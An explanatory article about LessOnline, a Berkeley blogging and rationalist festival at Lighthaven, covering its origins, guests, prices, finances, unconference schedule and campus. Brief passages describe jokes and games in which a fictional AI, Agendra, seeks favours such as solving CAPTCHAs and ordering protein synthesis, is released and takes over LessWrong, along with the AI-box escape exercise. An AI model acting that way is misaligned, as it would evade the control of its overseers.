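# How LessOnline works: attendee-run sessions, invited writers and the Lighthaven campus

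## What is LessOnline, and why was it started?

LessOnline is an annual three-day festival of blogging and truth-seeking in Berkeley, California. The organizers invite bloggers and authors, sell tickets to their readers, and leave much of the programme to attendees, who propose and run sessions themselves, a format known as an unconference. The festival's subtitle is "A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet", and a footnote adds that they strive to be less so. A pseudonymous blogger, nomagicpill (2025), who went to the second edition, described the weekend as two activities, going to sessions and talking to people, and advised anyone who likes neither not to attend.

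The name LessOnline plays on LessWrong, a forum and community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors. LessWrong's core texts are the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how human reasoning goes wrong and how to do better. The rationalist community consists of the people who gathered around LessWrong and related blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, to improve their reasoning. In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Ian Leslie (2025) describes a group that tries to compensate for the human brain's systematic errors and follows arguments even to uncomfortable conclusions. Leslie admires much of this but thinks that people who push too hard on rationality can end up in fantasy. Many rationalists fear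 that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, which explains much of how LessOnline's hosts spend their time and money.

Those hosts are Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. The site's team took that name in October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* entry. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's November 2024 fundraising appeal, its leader Oliver Habryka explained how it came to own a conference venue. In interviews, LessWrong users kept telling the team that they lacked collaborators and good feedback, problems that new website features could do little to solve. The team ran an office in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus of converted inn buildings and gardens with roughly 30,000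 square feet of space. Outside groups rent it for most of the events there. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that its own staff had organized only LessOnline and Inkhaven, a month-long residency for bloggers, that year.

### How it began

The idea for LessOnline came from Manifest, a three-day conference that Manifold ran in September 2023. Manifold is a company with an online prediction market, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. The conference took place at Lighthaven and drew 250 people, according to Manifold's *Manifest 2024* (2024). Raymond Arnold, a Lightcone staff member who writes as Raemon, said it left him feeling wholesome and excited in a way conferences had not for a long time. Part of the appeal for him was that the event was not too serious. Its theme was making predictions and seeing how they turn out, but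 people could discuss anything else, and nobody billed it as a meeting of people who were saving the world.

Manifold's team asked to come back in 2024 and suggested adding a "summer camp" before or after their conference, Manifest. Lightcone's staff decided to hold a related festival of their own, LessOnline, the weekend before Manifest and to put the camp in between, partly because some people would want to travel for both weekends. Ben Pace, who led the project at Lightcone, had also worked through about five other serious ideas with a teammate, some of them closer to workshops or academic conferences.

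Lightcone's staff also had their own gatherings to draw on. In 2021 Pace organized the Sanity & Survival Summit, a private event for 60 people, partly rationalists and partly professionals working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A hastily arranged successor called Palmcone followed a year later in the Bahamas, with 80 to 100 people. Arnold wanted LessOnline to have the atmosphere of Lightcone's private retreats of around 60 people, which were unhurried and offered a good chance of meeting a stranger worth several hours of conversation. He hoped to keep most of that atmosphere with 200 to 400 people but conceded that some would be lost. He described the event as "CFAR Reunion meets Manifest" (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist nonprofit in Berkeley), but admitted that this wouldn't help much for the many people who had been to neither.

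Pace was more cautious about what this history implied. He had once thought the Summit might become a yearly event, but Lightcone instead held Palmcone, opened an office for people working on existential risk, and then closed the office as it pulled back from that professional scene. When a LessWrong user asked in 2024 how likely a second LessOnline was, Pace told this story as one way things could go and gave the probability as 80%, then 50%, then 99%, and finally 30%. He was firmer in hoping that whatever Lightcone's events team did next would be open to anyone who bought a ticket, like LessOnline and unlike the private Summit.

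An open festival also suits Lightcone's longer plans for the campus. Habryka describes Lighthaven as a place where people visit for a weekend, some return for programmes lasting weeks or months, and a few stay as resident researchers. He estimates that a LessWrong reader usually needs three or four years of meeting people in person before becoming an active contributor. However, he wrote this about the whole campus, half a year after the first LessOnline, in a request for donations. Arnold and Pace gave their reasons before the event, mainly the wish for good company and good conversation, so their explanations are better evidence of why it started.

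### What the festival celebrates

In *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)*, Ben Pace (2024) announced "a festival celebrating truth-seeking, optimization, and blogging" and a chance to meet people known only by their usernames. The announcement didn't specify which bloggers Lightcone had in mind. Pace later tried to clarify this by naming three subcultures he admired and wanted to bring together.

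He began with aspiring rationalists, people who want to understand and improve how minds form beliefs and make decisions. Some work on the theory of decision-making, and others look for practical rules that keep a discussion focused on finding the truth.

Rational fiction is a less obvious choice. It covers stories whose characters think intelligently and whose worlds obey consistent rules, so that a reader with the same information could in principle reach the protagonist's conclusion first. Pace's example was a plot that depends on a rough estimate of how much steel it takes to withstand a magical blast. The genre's Reddit forum had 25,000 subscribers at the time. The genre also has close ties to LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote one of its most popular works, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and in a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had discovered the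 site through it.

Pace called the remaining group public worldview builders, or polymaths, and Arnold helped him describe it. It is the broadest of the three groups and best shows what the festival is for. They meant people who write in a style that has become less central to the internet with the rise of social media, which they described as "Longform, thoughtful writing, earnestly trying to figure stuff out." These writers pay attention to information about the world, piece it together into a coherent view, and draw out strong arguments to show others. Pace suspected that everyone on the guest list did this in some form, whatever their subject. He also hoped for bloggers on economics, statistics, history and finance, nerdy cartoonists, and researchers on genetic enhancement.

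LessWrong grew out of an online scene of economics bloggers, science bloggers, polymaths and New Atheists (writers who argued publicly against religion). Arnold explained the breadth of LessOnline's guest list by calling the event "a family reunion for the Blogosphere That Spawned" LessWrong, including descendants of that scene who had gone off in other directions. He compared it to a reunion of his own family where his mother gave a concert in honour of her own mother. Her tastes shaped the performance, but the concert was for everyone who came. Lightcone would likewise host and set the tone, but guests would not have to be rationalists. One guest, Andy Matuschak, develops tools for thinking and had not been closely involved with LessWrong. Arnold also wanted to see the writer David Chapman, who could not come that year. In Arnold's view, Chapman had set out to solve many of the same problems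 as Yudkowsky and had named the result "metarationality".

Arnold was unsure whether the comparison would fit the people who showed up. It seems to have fit the writers, at least. By the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure listed Chapman, Michael Nielsen and Scott Sumner among the writers near the rationalist community who love to come. The list also includes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who decided because of the event that he was a rationalist. But organizers have far more say over whom they invite than over who buys a ticket, so the list is weak evidence about the other attendees.

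The festival's name worked against this breadth. Arnold thought "LessOnline" was probably a mistake because people would take it for the LessWrong conference, though he had no better name to offer. He wanted people who were earnestly trying to find out what is true and explain it, whether or not they belonged to the rationalist social scene. But Pace's announcement had included the line "We're running a rationalist conference!" and given LessWrong users a discount based on their karma, the score they gain from other users' votes. One 2024 attendee later wrote that the messaging had made them expect to feel out of place as someone who didn't post much on LessWrong. They decided at the last minute to come, largely because they lived nearby, and thought it was great. Feedback from attendees cannot show how many people had the same worry and stayed home.

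### Dates and attendance

LessOnline has taken place three times, always at Lighthaven.

| Edition | Dates | Sign-ups or forecast beforehand | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31 May to 2 June | 270 signed up | Over 300 tickets sold, plus most of the 100 or more invited writers |
| 2025 (theme: "Original Seeing") | 30 May to 1 June | 577 (prediction market) | Over 600 |
| 2026 | 5 to 7 June | None for certain | None found |

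Lightcone reported 2024 attendance in two parts, which together suggest around 400 people, at the top of the range Arnold had expected. A couple of months before the 2025 event, traders on Manifold were predicting 577 attendees, and actual attendance was somewhat higher. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the 2025 event was the largest Lighthaven had hosted up to then.

On an undated copy of the event's website, Pace and the Lightcone team wrote that they expected about 700 people over the weekend, but the copy does not make clear which year they meant. In 2024, Pace guessed that the campus could hold about that many, so an edition of that size would leave little room for growth. *LessOnline 2026* (nomagicpill, 2026) describes rooms that were often packed at that year's festival but gives no total attendance, and Lightcone does not appear to have published one either.

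The 2025 theme comes from a passage in Robert Pirsig's novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that Yudkowsky quotes in the Sequences. A student who cannot think of anything to write about her town gets unstuck when her teacher tells her to describe a single building, starting with one brick. She has to look for herself, because she has heard nothing about the brick that she could repeat. The organizers encouraged people to work the idea into their sessions. Otherwise they expected the second festival to be much like the first, but with more people.

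As of early December 2026, there seems to be no announcement of a 2027 edition, but its prospects look better than the 30% chance Pace gave a second one. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the festival barely broke even in 2024, then made a modest profit in 2025 with about half as much work from the core team, which left it in a good position to continue every year. The host's future is the larger uncertainty. In the same post, Habryka expected Lightcone to shut down and begin selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. The campus was still in use for the festival in June 2026.

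### Summer Camp and Manifest

LessOnline is the first of three events held over ten days at Lighthaven. In 2026, LessOnline ran from Friday 5 to Sunday 7 June, Summer Camp from Monday to Thursday, and Manifest from 12 to 14 June. The 2024 events followed the same pattern, with Manifest ending on 9 June. In 2025, Manifest ran from 6 to 8 June, again the weekend after LessOnline, according to Manifold's *Manifest 2025* (2025). People can buy tickets to any combination of the three events.

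Lightcone runs LessOnline. Manifold runs Manifest together with Manifund, a related charity that helps projects raise money. It is less clear who ran Summer Camp. Manifold (2024) presented the first one as a collaboration with Lightcone, while an attendee writing in *Reflections on Less Online* took it to be "Manifest-branded". Manifest is the more conventional event in some respects, with sponsors and a career fair. For 2026 its organizers aimed for 500 to 650 people and described the festival as "ostensibly about prediction markets", which suggests they hold to the subject loosely.

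Summer Camp is the least structured of the three. The hosts provide housing, food and space, and the people who stay on bring the activities. They can work side by side during the day, go to casual talks and workshops in the evening, and sit around a fire at night. For the 2024 camp, Pace reported about 100 tickets sold and expected 20 to 30 people to live on site. When a visitor flying in from Australia asked whether to take the whole week off, Pace said there would be enough going on to fill it, but that someone could just as well work for two or three of the days. Plans that year included a trading class and some rationality workshops that Arnold meant to run. For 2026, Manifest's organizers suggested hackathons, tournaments, dance parties and intensive workshops lasting several days.

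Manifold's organizers called the ten-day format an experiment. They wondered whether people who keep running into each other for that long would form more lasting friendships and collaborations than at a two- or three-day conference.

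## Who is invited, who pays, and how much?

LessOnline's organizers invite some writers to attend for free, and everyone else buys a ticket. In 2024, they invited over 100 writers and sold over 300 tickets, so up to a quarter of attendees paid nothing. About half of the attendees came from California.

### The guest list

After announcing the first festival, Pace had sent about 80 emails and was still asking LessWrong users for contact details for writers he was trying to reach, including Christian Rudder, who had written the blog of the dating site OkCupid.

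The guests in 2024 included Yudkowsky, John Wentworth and Zack M. Davis from LessWrong, and Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write independent blogs that many rationalists read. The guests also included the economists Scott Sumner and David Friedman and the philosophers Agnes Callard and Joe Carlsmith. There were also fiction writers, including Alexander Wales, who wrote *Worth the Candle*, a popular work of rational fiction, and Alicorn, who writes glowfic, a kind of collaborative online story.

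Many of the guests publish on Substack, a platform for blogs and email newsletters, and Pace's announcement mentioned Substack handles alongside LessWrong usernames. The company seems to have no other role in LessOnline, and there is no sign that it sponsors the event. Manifold did list Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, as a guest of Manifest in 2025.

Lightcone named no individual writers when it announced the 2026 festival. *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), by a biologist who had just finished a PhD at Harvard, partly describes who attended the year before. The people there included Daniel Kokotajlo, a main author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*; the sex researcher Aella; and Jeff Kaufman, who talked with the biologist about detecting pandemics early. The biologist guessed that 80% of attendees worked in software and that 80% of those worked on AI, which would be nearly two-thirds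 of everyone there. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the crowd as a whole is less varied than the guest list.

### Telling people who gets in free

Lightcone was open about the free invitations, and this put at least one person off. In *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*, where Pace posted news before the 2024 event, a LessWrong user wrote that hearing about "over 100 free tickets" made them not want to buy one unless they were invited. They suspected they were unrealistically hoping to get one of the free places. They believed other events avoided the problem by listing confirmed attendees without saying who had paid.

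Pace thought openness was the right call because it had helped to get the event off the ground and show what kind of writing the festival was for, and because he considered openness good in general. But he admitted that the user was now less likely to come. The user said that they appreciated the honesty and didn't endorse their own reaction, which they put down to a craving for status. They gave a 65% chance that they would have bought a ticket anyway if they had been free that weekend.

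Pace's argument seems stronger. Keeping quiet would spare some feelings, but only by hiding from paying attendees that others got in free.

A more serious complaint about the list was that the festival's website showed invited writers alongside confirmed ones, in different colours. Elizabeth, a LessWrong user and confirmed guest, found this "misleading and mildly manipulative". Arnold agreed that it was mildly manipulative, though not enough to push hard for a change. Readers could tick a box to see only confirmed guests, and when Elizabeth asked other users how clear the list was, almost all of them found it intuitive. That settled most of her concerns. Still, someone deciding whether to spend $400 could reasonably want to know which writers would be there.

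### The Guardian's criticism

In June 2024, a week after that year's Manifest ended, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian on Lightcone and the events at Lighthaven. According to Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), a rebuttal by a Manifest attendee, they alleged that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had funded Lightcone, that Lightcone had used the money to buy Lighthaven, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists and eugenicists. Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the purchase.

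The criticism of speakers was about Manifest. One of its guests, Jonathan Anomaly, had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Another, the physicist Stephen Hsu, had resigned from a senior post at Michigan State University after campus groups accused him of promoting scientific racism.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, wrote in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024) that he had personally invited about 40 of the 60 special guests. Lightcone chose none of them, and Chen wrote that people should be angry with him, not with Lighthaven. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom attendees would enjoy hearing, and he didn't endorse everything they believed. His team had worried beforehand about inviting too many controversial people, so he also looked for guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". A professional forecaster replied that they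 stayed away from Manifest because of the controversial guests. A black attendee enjoyed the event but had almost skipped it because of one speaker, the political writer Richard Hanania.

The dispute also affected LessOnline. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, one person wrote that this sort of thing was part of why they had skipped Manifest and had at first hesitated about LessOnline, though being busy mattered more. One of LessOnline's organizers replied that they didn't think they had invited anyone even remotely racist or fascist, though they might have missed something. The organizer said they would have removed anyone whose blogging included racism from the list of blogs that Lightcone loves. They thought Manifest was much more willing to invite popular people who shared its interests, regardless of why those people were popular.

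The guest list partly supports this answer. Chen defended seven of Manifest's guests individually, and none of them is among the 24 writers Pace named when he announced LessOnline. However, Pace did name Cremieux Recueil, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about IQ and race, and some critics would probably exclude him. Lightcone also made money from hosting Manifest in 2024, and it will rent Lighthaven to almost anyone who pays enough.

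### Ticket prices

Lightcone raises the price as each festival approaches, and tickets have become more expensive every year.

| Edition | Early price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $400, minus one cent per point of karma | $500 from 13 May |
| 2025 | $450 until the end of March | Not known |
| 2026 | $550 | $675 from 7 April |
| 2026, All-Access | $1,250 | $1,500 |

The early price rose by 37.5% between 2024 and 2026, and the later price rose by 35%. The All-Access ticket appears to cover LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest together.

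The karma discount in 2024 was small for most people, more a friendly gesture to regulars than a real subsidy. A LessWrong user with 5,000 karma paid $350 instead of $400, and free admission required 40,000 karma. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that posts by people outside its Inkhaven residency averaged 27.8 karma in November 2025. At that rate, someone would need to write about 180 posts to save $50, although comments earn karma too. Lightcone didn't mention the discount when announcing the 2025 and 2026 festivals, so it probably ended after the first year.

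### What a ticket includes

The undated copy of the festival's website by Pace and the Lightcone team has the fullest account of the terms. It must date from 2025 or 2026, because it lists free entry for children aged 13 and under and no children's programme, whereas Lightcone sold children's tickets and daycare in 2024. 2026 is a slightly better guess, since its forecast is about 700 people and traders expected fewer in 2025.

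A full ticket covers Friday to Sunday and includes breakfast, lunch and dinner. Day passes cost less. Volunteers pay $350 and work three four-hour shifts. Those who find $350 too expensive can get a full refund after their shifts. This lets some people attend who otherwise couldn't afford to, as long as they can pay up front and get to Berkeley.

Buyers can get a full refund on a LessOnline or Summer Camp ticket until LessOnline begins, but Manifest may have its own rules. Guests who cancel a room at least a month ahead get a full refund, those who cancel at least two weeks ahead get half, and those who cancel later get nothing. In 2024 Pace was less formal and was happy to refund people if something surprising came up, unless he thought they were abusing his trust.

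Lodging was harder to get than tickets that year. Guests could book private rooms or beds in shared dorms, most of them on the campus and a few in a house one block away. Pace planned to fit more beds into some rooms to meet demand. Lightcone sent the address only to people who bought a ticket or asked for it. Habryka said people had tried to disrupt events before, and even the small inconvenience of finding the address put some of them off.

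Lightcone did more for families in 2024 than the later website describes. A child's ticket cost $50. Daycare ran from 10am to 7pm and cost about $10 an hour if parents booked ahead, or $30 on the day. Outside those hours, parents could use a nanny service for $45 an hour. Pace wanted people to bring their whole families for all three events, and recognized that parents would need to know about childcare before committing.

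### How the campus pays its way

Lighthaven depends on rent and donations far more than on LessOnline. In 2025 the campus cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. Donations to Lightcone Infrastructure covered the $400,000 difference. The costs included about $300,000 in property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get that money back and the campus will have nearly broken even for the year.

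Lightcone has not published LessOnline's ticket income. If 100 of the 600 people at the 2025 festival came free and the other 500 paid the early price of $450, tickets brought in about $225,000. Later buyers probably paid more, but day passes and refunds to volunteers would lower the total. This rough estimate equals about 7% of the campus's revenue, though Lightcone may not count ticket sales as part of that revenue.

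Lightcone put its profit from the 2025 festival at $50,000 to $100,000, but didn't say whether this accounts for the rent it gave up by using the campus itself. It estimated that Inkhaven lost about $50,000 overall, mainly because it could have rented the campus to someone else that month. The lost rent for LessOnline is probably lower. The campus earned an average of just under $9,000 a day in 2025, or about $26,000 over three days, although a weekend in early summer may well bring in more.

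Lightcone has an unusual way of setting rents for organizations it already knows. It asks them for the most they would be willing to pay, estimates how much hosting them would add to its costs, and charges the midpoint. For example, if an event costs Lightcone $100,000 to host and is worth $200,000 to its organizers, the rent is $150,000. On average, organizers valued their events at about twice the cost of hosting them. The method depends on trust, since organizers who understate what the campus is worth to them pay less.

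MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, booked the campus for five months of 2025 and provided about $1.2 million of the campus's revenue, but it is moving its summer programme to its own space. Habryka still expected campus revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, and noted that almost every other client brings in more per day than MATS.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone to recover about $5 million, and Lightcone eventually settled. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and an associated funder provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn therefore expects to halve what Lightcone would otherwise receive through his usual grant process until he has withheld $1.29 million.

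In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone asked for $2 million to carry on as before. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, although this may not include gifts made in other ways. Habryka had called $1.4 million the minimum for survival. If Lightcone raised only that much, he planned to mortgage a property it owns next to Lighthaven, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income.

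## How is the programme made?

Anyone with a LessOnline ticket can put on a session. According to Pace, Lightcone takes about a day to process the ticket, and the holder can then submit a session to a shared online schedule. The schedule is a grid of times and rooms, and people add to it throughout the weekend. There seems to be little vetting. One attendee who ran a talk in 2024 had the impression that almost any subject was acceptable.

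LessOnline's 2024 schedule lists about 150 entries in eight spaces, with limits ranging from seven people in Venus to 100 in Aumann Hall. Together the spaces could hold 337 people, fewer than the roughly 400 who came, so the programme only worked if many of them were doing something else at any given time.

At a typical unconference, attendees write the agenda when they arrive. They fill a large blank board with sessions, usually in one-hour blocks, and change it as they get to know each other. Two people who know different halves of a subject might host a session on it together. Most participants run at least one session.

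LessOnline is looser about some of this, since its schedule opens online before the event and far fewer people host. The 2024 schedule names about 100 hosts, roughly a quarter of attendees, and many of the hosts were invited writers. Most attendees therefore go to sessions that other people run, as they would at an ordinary conference. Still, Manifest's organizers described LessOnline 2026 as an unconference with a collaborative schedule, which is fair in the sense that anyone could have hosted.

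### Sessions arranged in advance

Lightcone also arranges some sessions with invited writers in advance. Before the 2024 festival, Ben Pace posted a tentative list and named two workshops he wanted to attend. Sarah Constantin would teach people to write a "fact post", an essay that starts from data instead of other people's opinions, and Alicorn would help them write their first glowfic. Pace had also called the LessWrong user Alkjash, who agreed to prepare two mathematics talks for a lay audience. Both workshops and both talks appear on the final schedule.

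A health blogger wrote in Pace's thread that they had already submitted talks on diet, exercise, running a first marathon in under three and a half hours, and why sugar is fine. Of these, only "Optimal Exercise" seems to have made it onto the LessOnline schedule. Pace planned to send round sign-up sheets for smaller contributions, such as lightning talks (very short talks given one after another).

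### What the organizers ask for

On the festival's website, Pace suggests several kinds of session besides lectures. Hosts can defend a claim they have thought about a lot against someone who disagrees, read out a new story, or teach a skill such as statistics, forecasting or investigative journalism. They can also repeat a talk they have given elsewhere and take questions. Musicians can start a jam session or lead a singalong.

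Attendees used most of these formats in 2024. The writer Duncan Sabien offered a session called "you can fight duncan about stuff". Alexander Wales presented conversations with his five-year-old son, and someone else ran a singing circle. Other sessions fit none of Pace's categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long posts on AI news, had a slot called "Zvi Does His Job". Attendees also listed a Friday night Shabbat service and a trip to Catholic Mass at a nearby church.

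The most unusual format on Pace's list is the memo session:

1. The host writes an essay of two to six pages before the session.
2. A small group reads it.
3. The group questions the author about its ideas.

Pace thinks it works best when the essay defends a strong or surprising claim that some people in the room will clearly reject.

In the podcast interview *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*, Habryka said Lightcone got the idea from *Working Backwards*, a book about how Amazon runs itself. Some Amazon meetings begin with 15 to 20 minutes of silence while everyone reads a memo and notes their questions and concerns. They then question the author and make a decision. Lightcone copied the practice for its own meetings and then built the Sanity & Survival Summit around it in 2021. The summit had no talks, and anyone who wanted to run a session had to write a memo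 of at least two pages. People read the memo in silence for at least ten minutes, wrote their thoughts on it, and then questioned its author. They often did a group activity afterwards.

Habryka thought people could skim a memo beforehand to judge whether the session was worth their time, when normally they would have only a title and a name. He also thought missing a session mattered less, because people could read the memo later and talk to its author. The summit's organizers also tried to keep every session to nine or ten people.

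Memos are optional at LessOnline, and few hosts seem to write them. No entry on the 2024 schedule has "memo" in its title. The closest is a session where people read and discussed a post called "The Proper Use of Emotions". This is a pity because choosing between sessions by title is one of the harder parts of the weekend, though several pages is a lot to ask of someone who thought of their session that morning.

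### What people put on

nomagicpill copied out some of the session descriptions from 2025, and they give a good idea of the range. Scott Sumner took questions on what went wrong in the 2008 financial crisis, what is going on with Japan's monetary policy, and what other economists are most wrong about. Another host brought a large selection of elastomeric respirators, which are reusable masks that filter very well, along with equipment for testing how they fit. The host's reasoning was that future pandemics are likely enough for everyone to own one, but not every mask fits every face. Someone else poured "beer that doesn't taste like beer" for people who prefer wine or cocktails.

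One attendee, a programmer who had lost their job, went to a session on how chip factories work and came away wanting to work on the automated systems that move materials around the factories. The same person got practical advice from a discussion group on GLP-1 drugs, which people take for diabetes and weight loss, and doubted that they could have found so many patients together anywhere else.

Hosts had to cope with very mixed audiences. The biologist who wrote *Notes from LessOnline 2025* gave a talk on growing human eggs from stem cells and struggled to make it clear to computer scientists without boring the other biologists. The writer's friend spoke about engineering bacteria to grow on Mars. At Daniel Kokotajlo's presentation on *AI 2027*, the biologist asked what was most important to work on apart from AI. Kokotajlo suggested prediction markets, to predict AI better.

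At the 2026 festival, nomagicpill went to a session about Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, and why his election would help AI go well. They found it convincing enough to donate $500 to his campaign. Elsewhere on the campus, people gathered to try strange sensations, including holographic chocolate and the thermal grill illusion, in which a mixture of warm and cool bars feels painfully hot.

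Open scheduling also makes it easy to act on ideas that come up during the weekend. In 2025 nomagicpill almost persuaded someone to host a session on the history of firearms a few hours before that person's flight home. When a session of improvisation games appeared on the schedule twice by mistake, people turned up for the duplicate and reportedly made it work.

### What the organizers plan themselves

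Lightcone opens and closes the weekend with ceremonies that bring most of the festival together. At the 2025 opening, an organizer asked people to think of a word that described those present, and the biologist chose "curiosity". Pace advised everyone at the same ceremony to skip the scheduled sessions. At the closing session, attendees gave feedback on the weekend.

The best-loved event is a dance concert by the Fooming Shoggoths, a fictional band. Lightcone's staff make the songs with Suno, a program that generates music from lyrics and a description of the style. The name combines "foom", slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, with "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that people often use as an image for AI language models.

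The music began as an April Fools' joke in 2024. In *I Have Been A Good Bing*, the announcement of the first album, a support agent called Agendra offers to record the music with some friends in return for favours such as reading CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep bots out) and placing orders for protein synthesis. The first album mostly set existing writing to music. The second has 13 songs, almost all with new lyrics. Habryka wrote 11 of them, and Arnold and Pace wrote one each, according to *You Have Not Been a Good User (LessWrong's second album)*.

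Attendees surveyed by Lightcone after the 2024 festival named the concert as a favourite session more often than any other. In 2025 the music included new songs, with breaks to explain them, and the crowd sat down for a run of sombre ones in the middle. One person who filmed a few minutes for their partner noticed that nobody else had a phone out. The biologist found the songs uneven but liked "The Ninth Night of November", about the collapse of FTX. Their reasons were personal, since FTX's foundation had told them on 3 November 2022 that they were getting a grant and on 14 November that the money was gone.

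*Puzzle Hunt Credits* lists 31 people who worked on the 2024 puzzle hunt, including seven who created puzzles, five writers and five engineers. Solving each of the first six puzzles gave players the combination to a locked box, which contained wooden medallions and a QR code that led to a second layer of puzzles. Players who finished the hunt discovered that they had released the rogue AI Agendra, which then took over Lightcone and LessWrong.

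One attendee had guessed that something like this would happen, because the locked boxes reminded them of the AI-box experiment, a role-playing exercise in which an AI tries to talk a human into letting it out. They had dropped out of the hunt because finishing it would have meant missing too much else, but they left notes warning other players not to open the last box. One note disappeared, and they couldn't tell whether the story's villain or the organisers had taken it. The final puzzle did not involve a box. The attendee was disappointed that the hunt did not return in 2025.

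Quiethaven, new that year, was an hour on Sunday that Lightcone set aside for silence across the whole campus so that people could write or think. Staff enforced it with spray bottles, which they later used on Pace at the closing ceremony. The attendee who had left the notes liked the hour very much because, for once, they weren't worried about missing something.

At least one person complained in the event's chat. Their reasons don't seem to have survived, but the drawback is clear, since people who had flown in from across the country to talk to each other lost an hour of conversation. A quiet room would have been less of an imposition, but it wouldn't have offered the same relief, because the sessions and conversations would have carried on outside.

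### The costs of an open schedule

Hosts choose a room without knowing how many people will come. nomagicpill noticed the results in 2025, when a well-known speaker or popular topic drew far more interest than other sessions. Attendance was uneven again in 2026, when rooms were often packed but a few very specialized sessions had almost nobody. nomagicpill wrote that some sessions had "sold out", which could mean people could reserve places that year, or could just be a figure of speech.

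*LessOnline 2025* (2025), Lightcone's announcement of the second festival, includes about 15 complaints about the first. One person called the sessions "very hit and miss", and another wasn't sure which would be worthwhile. Someone else found Glass Hall and Bayes Attic, which each had a limit of 35, crowded and annoying to get in and out of because there were no gaps between sessions. Lightcone chose which complaints to print, so they show what kinds of problem people had but not how common each one was.

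Other conventions deal with crowding by scheduling popular events at the same time to split the audience. LessOnline can't easily do this as long as anyone can schedule anything. Its sessions clash by accident, which is hardest on little-known hosts. In 2024, an introduction to goth culture coincided with Scott Alexander reading from his novel *Unsong*. One attendee was curious about the goth session but went to the reading instead, and felt sorry for the goth session's host.

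They had the same trouble with their own talk, on the difficulties of modifying old cartridge games. The audience was tiny, although several people said afterwards that they had considered going but had forgotten or had a conflict. For their second talk, a few days later during Summer Camp, they booked the room where Aella was holding a marshmallow fight and took the slot straight after it, hoping that people would be too lazy to leave. The room was mostly full, but the talk was a comic rant about web technology, few listeners worked in tech, and the speaker couldn't tell how many jokes had worked.

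Experienced unconference hosts find that some of the best sessions happen when only a few people show up, because the group can drop the plan and go deeper into what interests them. This is more likely with a discussion than with a heavily prepared talk.

By 2025 Lightcone had finished renovating the last building on the campus, which provided more rooms for sessions. But attendance grew by about half that year, and more rooms also mean more sessions at the same time. Lightcone cheerfully acknowledged that attendees had complained of too many interesting things happening, and said it expected even more. There is no sign that it added gaps between sessions.

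Extra rooms alone wouldn't have solved the crowding either. In 2025, one attendee often found Bayes Ground, a ground-floor session room, mostly empty while Aumann Hall and the courtyard were uncomfortably full. Counting how many people planned to attend each session would probably help more, since hosts could then move to a room of the right size.

The schedule also went up earlier in 2025. Someone had asked for this after the first festival so they could better judge what they were paying for, though Lightcone may have had other reasons. The earlier schedule left less room for talks that people decided to give during the festival. In 2024 the grid had been largely empty at the start, and the attendee who spoke about cartridge games added their talk only after others at the festival encouraged them. When they looked for a slot the next year, the schedule was mostly full before the event began.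 They admitted they were biased because they wanted a slot themselves, and in any case they fell ill before they could give another talk.

Still, their complaint points to a real conflict between people deciding whether to buy a ticket, who want to see a full programme, and people who get an idea on Saturday afternoon and need an empty room. Lightcone could serve both by publishing most of the schedule early and holding back a room or two until the festival starts. The same attendee suggested something similar for Summer Camp in 2025, when paid workshops took over the session halls during the day. They understood that the workshops probably helped pay for Lighthaven, but wanted at least one hall left free for whatever people came up with.

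## How do the campus and the organizers' choices shape conversation?

Arnold was counting on the venue to give LessOnline the feel of a 60-person retreat. Lightcone had built Lighthaven with "warm, delightful, focused intellectual conversation" as a main priority. People there could have what felt like a private talk by a fire while hundreds of others were nearby, many at fires of their own.

### The layout of the campus

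Much of the thinking behind Lighthaven comes from the ranch where Lightcone held its 2021 summit. The ranch had five buildings around a large field, and people sat on the porches or on couches in the middle. They were far enough apart to talk privately, but anyone could look across the field and find the person they wanted. In *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, Habryka calls this "privacy with mutual visibility". He thinks a venue needs both, because sending messages and setting up meetings is too much work.

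Lighthaven is a more compact version of the same plan. Its buildings stand around a courtyard and gardens and are named in alphabetical order: Aumann Hall, Bayes House, Cantor Cottage, Darwin Den and Eigenspace. Habryka puts the campus at 20,000 square feet indoors and 30,000 outdoors, so the 30,000 in Lightcone's fundraising appeal must refer to something else. The *Lighthaven* listing on the venue rental site Peerspace advertises room for 600 people, including at least 200 in the gardens around Bayes House. Attendance in 2025 was close to 600, though people with day passes would not all have been there at once.

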